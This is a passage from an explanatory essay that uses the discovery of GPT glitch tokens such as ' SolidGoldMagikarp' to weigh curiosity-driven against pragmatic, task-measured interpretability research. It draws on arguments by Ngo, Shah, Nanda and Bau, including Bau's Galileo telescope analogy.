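Researchers have argued about that second question ever since, mostly without mentioning glitch tokens. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Charbel-Raphaël that one can't justify new science by its uses, because people can seldom foresee a breakthrough's uses. He thought people working on AI safety reason too much backwards from the outcome they want and too little forwards from whatever gives them useful feedback. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind took a similar view of long-range planning but also liked practical tasks, because a researcher who has misunderstood a model will fail at them.

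The glitch tokens give some support to both kinds of research. Working backwards from a catastrophe would not have led anyone to a list of Reddit usernames. But the two researchers looked at the embedding clusters because they were building a tool, and they might never have checked them without that practical need.

In a later review of his own article, Charbel-Raphaël still couldn't name a technique from mechanistic interpretability (the detailed reverse-engineering of models) that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. But he had become more sympathetic to exploratory work and thought he had been wrong to dismiss the value of understanding models better.

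In 2025 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued for "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers give up on explaining whole models and measure their progress on tasks that matter for safety. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposes a related standard, which is to judge an insight by the concrete decisions it makes possible outside the field. The glitch tokens do well by that standard now, since a developer can use them to decide which tokens to repair. They would have done badly in early January 2023, when they were a few odd strings near the centre of some clusters and had not helped anyone make a decision.

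*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that interpretability methods have extra overhead and are then judged against methods that don't examine the model's internals, so the work that survives is whatever performs best, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The glitch tokens fit this objection fairly well. A plain sweep of the vocabulary would have found more of them than Rumbelow and Watkins's search around the centroid. But a benchmark can only compare methods on a known problem, and this one became known through exploring the embeddings.

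David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, answered Nanda with an example from the history of the telescope. According to *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were doing valuable practical work in 1600 by grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo improved the newly invented spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification, and the Venetian senate doubled his salary because the instrument made distant ships visible. He then pointed it at the sky, with no such practical purpose, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

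A reader objected that Galileo had not acted out of idle curiosity, because he had been thinking for years about whether the Earth goes round the Sun and hoped that observing the sky would help settle it. Bau agreed and revised the passage. The story also shares a weakness with the glitch-token case as evidence for curiosity-driven research, since people rarely tell stories about those who pointed a new instrument at something and saw nothing of interest.

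The reader's correction also applies to the glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins were building a tool, had an expectation about what they would see, and noticed when it failed. Their work was undirected only in the sense that no particular threat guided their search. Unlike Wallace and colleagues, who had apparently looked up a token at the centre of some model's embeddings in 2019, they asked what the strange string was.

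Rumbelow and Watkins's project took two months and had practical uses in view from the start, so it could easily have fitted into a programme like Nanda's, which would measure progress on safety tasks. Their detour is harder to fit in. The team would have had to let two people put the tool aside and find out why a chatbot couldn't say " SolidGoldMagikarp", with no reason to think that the answer would be useful.
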